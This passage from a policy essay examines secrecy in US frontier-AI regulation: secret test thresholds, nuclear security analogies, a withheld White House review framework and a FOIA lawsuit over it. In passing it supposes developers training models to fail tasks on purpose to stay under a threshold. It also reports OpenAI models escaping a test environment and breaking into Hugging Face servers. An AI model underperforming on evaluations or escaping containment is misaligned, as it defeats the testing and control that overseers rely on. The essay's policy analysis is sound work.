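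Two agencies would be the best choice for frontier AI, provided that the law allows a few narrow exceptions to the barrier between them. The adviser could keep a fault confidential for perhaps 30 days while the lab repaired it. It would have to tell the regulator if the lab missed the deadline without an agreed extension, or immediately if thieves seemed to be inside already. The regulator could still punish anything its own inspectors found, unless the lab had a receipt showing that it had reported the fault first.

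Finding the adviser is harder. The NSA knows the most about foreign attackers, but after this autumn labs may read its suggestions as orders. CAISI knows the labs better but belongs to the department that sent the June directive. Congress could keep CAISI there and make it a crime for its staff to share what a lab tells them in confidence with the rest of the department, unless one of the exceptions applies. Such a law would reassure labs more than a promise, which the next secretary could withdraw.

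Under these rules, the head of security could report the maintenance link on a Monday. By Wednesday, the adviser could have warned the other labs about links from the same supplier without naming her lab. If she closed the link by the 30-day deadline, she would owe nothing, even if an inspector had noticed it in the second week. If it was still open after the deadline and she had no extension, the regulator would hear about it the next morning.

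## Rules that licensees or the public cannot read

A licensee's head of security who finds an old maintenance link can report it as a fault only if she knows that a licence condition forbids it. If the regulator wrote that condition because of intelligence about a foreign service, officials may want to hide the condition from the public, and perhaps from most of her colleagues. The harm depends on what they hide, because a licence condition is law, whereas only the company has to follow its own security plan.

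### Plans, thresholds and rules

A plan describes how one company guards its own property. A threshold is a number or test result that determines which companies a rule covers, or how strong their defences must be. A rule sets out what people must do, who judges whether they have done it, and what happens if they haven't.

| What officials keep secret | Best reason for secrecy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
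| A plan | It would help a thief get in | Outsiders cannot check the defences |
| A threshold | Companies would aim just below it | Companies cannot tell whether the rule covers them |
| A rule | The duty itself would reveal what the government knows | People who have not seen it cannot follow it, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it evenly |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the plan. The regulator can offset much of the harm from secrecy by publishing summary figures from its inspections.

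Keeping test questions secret does little harm, but keeping the threshold for passing secret does more. Driving examiners, for example, don't tell learners the route, but they do publish the rules of the road and the standard for passing. Suppose the government scores models from 0 to 100 on hacking ability and delays the release of any model that scores above a certain number. If everyone knew that the number was 60, a developer could stop training at 59 or teach its model to fail a few tasks on purpose. If the number is secret, the developer can't do this as easily, but it also can't tell its customers when the model will go on sale.

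Some developers would work out the secret threshold sooner than others. Suppose a developer can estimate its own scores and learns after each submission only whether the model was above the threshold. If it could choose the scores freely, each submission would halve the range in which the threshold might lie, and seven submissions would narrow a 100-point range to less than one point. Developers can't control real models' scores that precisely, but a large lab that submits a model every two months will still soon know roughly where the threshold is, while a start-up submitting its first model won't.

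A secret rule is sometimes reasonable. If the regulator publicly ordered every licensee to remove one make of remote-management card, a foreign service exploiting the cards would learn that someone had discovered its method. Officials could keep the order from the public until the cards were gone, but licensees would need to know about it to carry it out.

Hiding a rule from the people who must obey it is much worse. In 2002 John Gilmore, an American civil liberties campaigner, tried to board a domestic flight without showing identification. Airline staff told him about a government identification policy, but nobody would show him the text, because it was Sensitive Security Information. A federal appeals court read the policy in private and ruled against him in 2006, partly because the staff had told him what he had to do. He still could not check whether they had described the policy correctly.

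FOIA requires agencies to publish their generally applicable rules in the Federal Register, and an unpublished rule cannot adversely affect anyone who lacked actual and timely notice of it. If a regulator showed an unpublished rule to only five developers, it might be able to enforce the rule against them, but it would have trouble enforcing it against a developer that had not seen it.

### The nuclear design-basis threat

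The nuclear security rule 10 CFR 73.1 is public, but the numbers behind it are secret. It describes the attackers that power stations and certain fuel plants must be able to defeat. They are well trained and "willing to kill or be killed", and they know which equipment to destroy. They may come in one group or several, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from an employee. The rule also covers vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyber attacks.

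That description is public, but it leaves out the number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bomb. Those details are in the adversary characteristics documents, which power stations receive as Safeguards Information. Some of the details for plants that handle weapons-grade material are classified.

To set these requirements, the NRC's analysts read reports from the intelligence agencies and the FBI, and study the weapons and tactics that terrorists and criminals have used around the world. They then judge which of these someone could plausibly use against an American plant. The staff recommend changes, and the agency's commissioners vote on them. A licensee learns only that its guards must now be able to stop someone carrying a new weapon, never which source reported it.

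When a rule's details are secret, companies can also lobby over them without the public seeing. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose auditors had studied the secret material, found the process generally logical. But the analysts had changed some of their proposals after hearing from the industry, which made it look as though they had considered what companies found reasonable to defend against as well as what terrorists could do. The commissioners also removed some weapons that the staff had recommended including. The GAO asked them to adopt explicit criteria for such decisions. The public learned about this only because the auditors could see the details.

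The public part is useful too, because outsiders can see what it omits. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC issued secret orders in 2003 that toughened the threat plants must defend against. Congress then required it to write a rule, which it finished in 2007 after taking public comments. The rule did not require plants to defend against hijacked aircraft. The advocacy group Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a Californian group that opposes the Diablo Canyon nuclear station, sued over the omission. They could argue their case without seeing any of the secret numbers, but they lost in 2009 because the court accepted that the NRC could leave defending against aircraft largely to the armed forces and other agencies.

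#### Testing with mock attacks

Because a guard force can meet every requirement of its plan and still lose a fight, the law has since 2005 required the NRC to test power stations with mock attacks at least once every three years. The attackers use weapons fitted with lasers, and sensors record who has been hit. The attackers try to reach a set of equipment whose loss could damage the reactor's core. If they reach all of it, the defence has failed, and the station has to put temporary protection in place while it fixes the cause.

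The tests are less realistic than they sound. The station knows roughly when the mock attack is coming, so that guards don't fire real bullets at the attackers. In 2004 the industry's trade association hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers, although Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear stations. The NRC reports the results to Congress every year in a classified version and a public one, which gives totals without naming the stations that failed.

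An AI regulator could copy this arrangement. Its public rule might require licensees to be able to stop a foreign intelligence service that has one employee's help and a year to prepare. The annex, which licensees would read, would give the attacker's budget, tools and known methods. Hired testers would then try to reach a dummy file stored next to the model weights.

But testers could not match the resources of the attacker described in the draft SL5 standard. The regulator could partly compensate by giving a small team of testers the kind of inside information that RAND recommends. Even then, a lab that passed would have shown only that it could stop that team.

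The public text would also have to specify where the company's duty ends. Nuclear operators do not have to protect their plants against attack by an "enemy of the United States". The rule dates from the 1960s, when a Florida resident objected that a planned reactor was within reach of Cuba. A court upheld the rule in 1968. An AI licence can't copy this exception, because states are the main threat. It would need a narrower one, for instance requiring the company to detect a foreign agent on its staff but not to repel commandos. Investors, insurers and the armed forces have a reason to know which defences the company is paying for.

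### The order's classified benchmark

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the voluntary scheme of June 2026, keeps much more secret. It directed several agencies to develop, within 60 days, a classified way to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The wording suggests the NSA director sets the threshold, and presumably decides which models exceed it.

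The NSA is a sensible choice to judge hacking skill, since it employs some of the best hackers in the world. It also has its own interest in what a new model can do. The order requires the NSA to consult others, but none of them has to agree.

A developer has no right to see the assessment of its own model. The order, as published in the Federal Register, directs officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and a closing clause states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. A nuclear operator can at least read the details of the attacker it must defeat, but an AI developer could learn that its model is covered without learning which tasks the model completed or how close it came to the threshold.

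The law firm Mintz (2026) contrasts this approach with state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which use the amount of computing power that went into a model. A developer can count its own computing and know months in advance whether it is covered. But computing power is a poor measure of hacking skill. A small model trained specifically to break into computer systems may be more dangerous than a much larger one built to write advertisements.

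The two methods would work well together. Every developer above a public computing threshold would have to submit its models, and the secret test would be used only to determine which models had to wait. Combining the methods would matter more if the scheme became compulsory. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm. If a classified score were the only trigger, a company could be penalized for not submitting a model it had no way of knowing was covered.

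The order also promises developers some secrecy through confidentiality and insider-risk terms on the government's use of an unreleased model. A developer would want these terms to bind officials, who might otherwise copy the model or tell a competitor about it. The order leaves the details to a separate framework.

### A framework that only some companies have seen

Officials finished that framework by August 1. On August 3 an unnamed White House official told Axios that it was complete but would not say what was in it, adding that the government would not "broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified. The next day the White House went through it with a group of companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and that those present agreed to the arrangement. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under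 wraps* reported that companies without an invitation still did not know what was in it. The June order does not require the framework to be published.

Some of the framework's contents leaked, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), written for its lawsuit over the framework, collects the press reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define "advanced" or the threat. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several parts of the government would carry out the 30-day review. During the review, a covered model would stay in a high-security environment that logs access, and even the company's employees would face limits on using it.

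If the reports are right, the government already has a security rule for frontier developers. The order presented insider-risk terms as a condition on the government's access, but in the framework they seem to have become partly a duty of the companies. The companies' engineers may be unable to use a model they have just built, and they might not be allowed to read the rule that prevents them.

#### The request and the lawsuit

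On August 7, Protect Democracy, which says its mission is to prevent the United States from becoming more authoritarian, sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the text, the participants' names and the legal authority for both the framework and the vulnerability clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also asked for an index explaining, record by record, why anything was withheld.

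The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed in court. The group sued in Washington on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) claims that the agencies should have expedited the requests and were unlawfully withholding the records. The group asked the court to order an adequate search by September 15 and the release of all non-exempt records by September 30. It said it was not seeking the classified benchmark or the threshold.

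The group argued that it needed the records quickly because they would soon be out of date. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, and each release applies rules that outsiders cannot examine. Congress also had to decide whether to renew CISA 2015, on which GOLD EAGLE's information sharing depends. Courts have sometimes set firm deadlines for such reasons, for example ordering the release of records about the census before the count ended.

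In mid-September the two sides agreed to narrow the request to four categories. On October 30 the government answered that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index:

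| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | Classified; protected by CISA 2015; privileged |
| Draft executive order, dated May 24, which discusses legal authority | 7 | Privileged |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release | 46 | Classified; protected by CISA 2015; confidential business information |

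The government's case is strongest on the messages. It says officials took the partners' names from confidential customer lists, and a company's customer list is ordinary commercial information. The messages date from June 25 to September 17. The earliest was sent the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and five weeks before the framework existed.

Its case for withholding the framework itself looks weaker. The official's remark in August suggested that the text was unclassified, yet the index treats it as classified. The official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the document after the request arrived. A judge would probably want to know which, and whether everyone who read it at the August meeting had a clearance. The letter says that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, which doesn't exactly match the wording for any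 of the three standard levels.

CISA 2015 is also an odd ground for withholding the framework. It protects threat information that companies share, and a procedure that officials wrote does not obviously qualify. The privilege for internal deliberations normally covers advice given before a decision, so it fits a finished framework poorly. The president's communications have a broader privilege, but in 2013 a Washington judge refused to apply it to an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely. She criticised the government for claiming a power to govern by "secret law". Officials have shared the AI framework further than that directive, since private companies have seen it.

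The draft order is the only record the government identified on legal authority. It predates the signed order by nine days, so the agencies either have no later document explaining their powers or did not think the request covered it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds by early November, and there seems to have been none by early December. The framework is seven pages long, so the judge could read all of it in private in a few minutes.

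### Why officials want secrecy and critics want publication

The best argument for secrecy is that a developer who knew the test's tasks could train its model on them, and the score would no longer show what the model could do to an unfamiliar system. The tasks may also reveal what the government knows. If one of them required a model to break into a router through a flaw that only the NSA had found, publishing the task would give the flaw away. A foreign intelligence service could even learn from the threshold which attacks American officials consider hard.

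A Semafor columnist partly defended secrecy along these lines, suggesting that early review could give the government a head start on offensive and defensive hacking, which it would want to keep private anyway. But the columnist also accepted that secret approval does not inspire confidence, and noted that nobody tests medicines or cars that way. The columnist suggested that the government has little to hide because the science of testing models is so immature. That may be true, but it weakens the case for secrecy, because the government would lose little by publishing a framework that contains few secrets.

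An agency can publish a document and still change it quickly, since it can post a revised version within a day. Public comment takes time, but a voluntary framework can usually do without it. This answers officials who could defend leaving a document unpublished because that makes it easy to change. They could point out that AI models change far faster than reactors, and that the NRC published its general rule on Safeguards Information only in 2008, seven years after the attacks that prompted it.

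Critics care mostly about how officials use the power to choose. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a White House that secretly lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but refuses the Democrats. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that officials chose a trusted partner for political reasons. But the evidence that could prove or disprove it is in the 28 messages that the government is withholding.

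A left-right coalition of more than two dozen groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president on September 9 to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some passages may need to stay secret. It argues that rules known only to the largest companies will help those companies keep newcomers out, and that Congress can't sensibly write a law on frontier AI without knowing how the existing scheme works. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) adds that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source firms out of its discussions.

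Independent testers have a more practical problem, because they cannot see what the government tests for. In July, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published an analysis based on roughly 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy points out in its complaint that none of the people now working on such escapes can know whether the government's review tests for them. Those people may be repeating the government's work, or leaving a gap that they assume it covers.

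Foreign governments don't know how the rules affect them either. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other countries, a question that matters to Britain's testers. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wrote before the August meeting that companies needed "clear rules, not constantly changing dictates", according to Fortune (2026). Senate Democrats claimed that the confusion was driving American firms towards cheaper Chinese models, though price alone would explain much of that.

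Officials have good reasons to hide the test, and critics mainly want to see the procedure, so the two sides are largely arguing about different parts of the rules. The names of the trusted partners are the hardest case. Publishing them could help a thief who wants an unreleased model find the partner with the weakest defences, though that reason for secrecy no longer applies once the model is on sale.

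### What a company can demand to see

A company that loses a licence because of secret evidence has some constitutional protection. In 2012 Ralls, a Chinese-owned American company, bought several wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases, ordered it to stop building. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the projects. The government did not tell the company what evidence it had.

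In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government had denied Ralls due process. Before the government takes a company's property, it must tell the company what it intends to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the court held that it could still review the procedure. Ralls never won the right to see classified evidence or to keep the wind farms, and it settled with the government the following year.

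An AI developer whose regulator suspended an existing licence could make a similar argument. A developer applying for its first licence would have a weaker claim, because it would have no property to lose yet. A developer that received an export directive, as Anthropic did in June, would fall somewhere between the two. Anthropic had a product on sale, but the Supreme Court said in 1933 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. A statute should specify when a licence becomes the developer's property.

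In August 2026 a judge ruled against the government in a dispute of this kind, finding several of its actions against Anthropic unlawful, including the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

*Ralls* gives officials a bad incentive, since the more evidence they classify, the less they have to show. A 1980 law partly solves this problem in criminal courts by allowing a judge to let prosecutors replace a classified document with an unclassified summary if the defendant can still mount a fair defence. An AI regulator could be required to give labs similar summaries. A lab could check a summary such as "a reliable source reports unauthorised copying from your north site in May" against its logs, but it could not answer a vague one such as "we have concerns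 about your security".

### What the public can demand to see

Outsiders have had less success. In the 1970s, for example, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace asked to see the security plan for Diablo Canyon. An NRC appeal board ruled that the group could see the relevant parts if it found a qualified expert and promised secrecy, and the board later heard the dispute in closed session. The group didn't persuade the board that the plan was inadequate, but an opponent had examined the plan, apparently without its secrets leaking.

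Courts have been reluctant to make the agency give such access. In 1986 the full D.C. Circuit voted five to four not to consider transcripts of a closed meeting in which the commissioners had discussed earthquakes and emergency plans at Diablo Canyon. The majority wanted a strong showing of bad faith first, which is hard to make when the best evidence for it would be in the transcripts.

Twenty years later the group won on a larger issue. The NRC had refused to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on a planned store for used fuel, partly because it couldn't discuss them in public. The Ninth Circuit held in 2006 that secrecy might change how the agency studied those effects but did not excuse it from studying them. The NRC then did the study and found no significant effect. The group asked for a closed hearing to test the secret parts, and the NRC refused. In 2011 the same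 court upheld the refusal because neither environmental law nor the Atomic Energy Act entitled the group to a closed hearing.

If Congress passed an AI statute without a provision for closed hearings, there would therefore probably be none. Congress could give a right of access to people who can show a specific dispute and relevant skill, as the NRC's rules do for Safeguards Information. It would also have to decide who may start a dispute. People near a reactor have an obvious stake in its licence, but theft of a frontier model could harm anyone, and rival labs would be keen to take part. Giving access only to independent experts would keep the rivals out.

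### Remedies

The most effective remedy is a public rule with a secret annex. The government could apply it to the existing framework without any new law, and the seven pages might divide roughly like this:

| Part of the framework | Public now | Secret annex | When to release the annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | The kind of capability, in words | Test tasks and the threshold | When a new test replaces them, unless a task reveals a live flaw |
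| How companies must guard a model under review | The duties and who has them | Sites, products and settings | Never, while they are in use |
| Who may use a model early | The criteria | Names of the partners | When the model goes on sale |
| Who decides, and how to object | Everything | Nothing | No annex needed |

A company that wanted early access would have to agree in advance to be named later. Most would probably accept, since many already publicize such access. A small water company might have good reason to refuse if naming it would reveal which of its systems were weak. The framework could allow exceptions if an official signed each one.

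Officials could still move an embarrassing duty into the annex, so someone outside the agency has to read it, ideally cleared reviewers. They could run the benchmark on several companies' models and confirm in one public sentence that officials had applied the same threshold to all. They could also check the list of trusted partners against the criteria. It would be hard to find reviewers who understand frontier models, can get a clearance and do not depend on a lab or the administration for their income. A statute should give them fixed terms and let them publish dissents with the secret details removed.

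Lawyers can do something similar in individual cases. Britain uses "special advocates", security-cleared barristers who see secret evidence and argue for a person who can't see it. After reading it, they generally need permission to discuss the case with that person. The House of Lords therefore ruled in 2009 that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must be told enough about the allegations to give useful instructions. An advocate for a lab would be most helpful with a technical adviser, because the dispute might depend on a log file that few barristers could understand.

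Inspectors general are the cheapest option, since most large agencies already have one. They can read secret files and interview staff. But each one oversees a single agency, and officials from several agencies carry out the framework's reviews. The White House offices that coordinate the framework have no inspector general of their own. In January 2025, President Trump also dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

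Reports to Congress have worked tolerably for the nuclear mock attacks, partly because a public version goes out with the secret one. A report that only a few members can read is much weaker. From 2006 a secret court approved the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records under the Patriot Act. Members of the intelligence committees knew how the government read the law, and Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that people would be stunned to learn of it, but he couldn't say why. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked the court's order. Until then, nobody with an interest in challenging the programme had been able to argue against it in open court. In 2015 the first federal appeals court to decide whether the Act authorised the programme held that it never had.

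Release dates don't require a trusted overseer, as long as someone has the right to sue if officials miss one. The usual periods for classified information, often 10 or 25 years, are far too long for a test of AI models, which may be obsolete within a year. The government could start by releasing the early messages about trusted partners. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available to everyone in July, so a thief would now gain little from learning who had it in June.
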